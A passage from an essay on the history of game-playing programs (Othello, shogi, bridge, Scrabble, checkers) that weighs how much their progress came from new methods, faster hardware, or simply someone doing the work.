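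Ideas are also difficult to separate from hardware, because many of them needed fast computers. Buro fitted Logistello's tables by linear regression, a method about two centuries old, but he needed millions of scored positions. Training Bonanza's full set of weights took a week on one workstation, and would have taken almost two years on a computer a hundred times slower. Levy proposed sampling hidden bridge hands in 1989, nine years before GIB used the idea successfully. GIB took about 50 seconds to solve 50 sampled deals. If computers became ten times faster every five years, the same calculation would have taken about 50 minutes in 1989, far too long to choose a single card.

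Scrabble depended less on hardware. Learning the tile values took Sheppard's computer a day, while typing in the dictionary took him months. Progress on the basic evaluation, at least, seems to have depended mostly on someone doing the work. Maven's simulations needed more computing power, so hardware may have limited its later progress.

Othello provides the best evidence for the role of method because Buro tested old and new programs on the same computers. In checkers, speed and storage clearly mattered, but there is no way to tell how many years the lack of interest added. Even a rough estimate of how much difficulty and neglect each slowed progress in bridge bidding would require a well-funded attempt at the full game.
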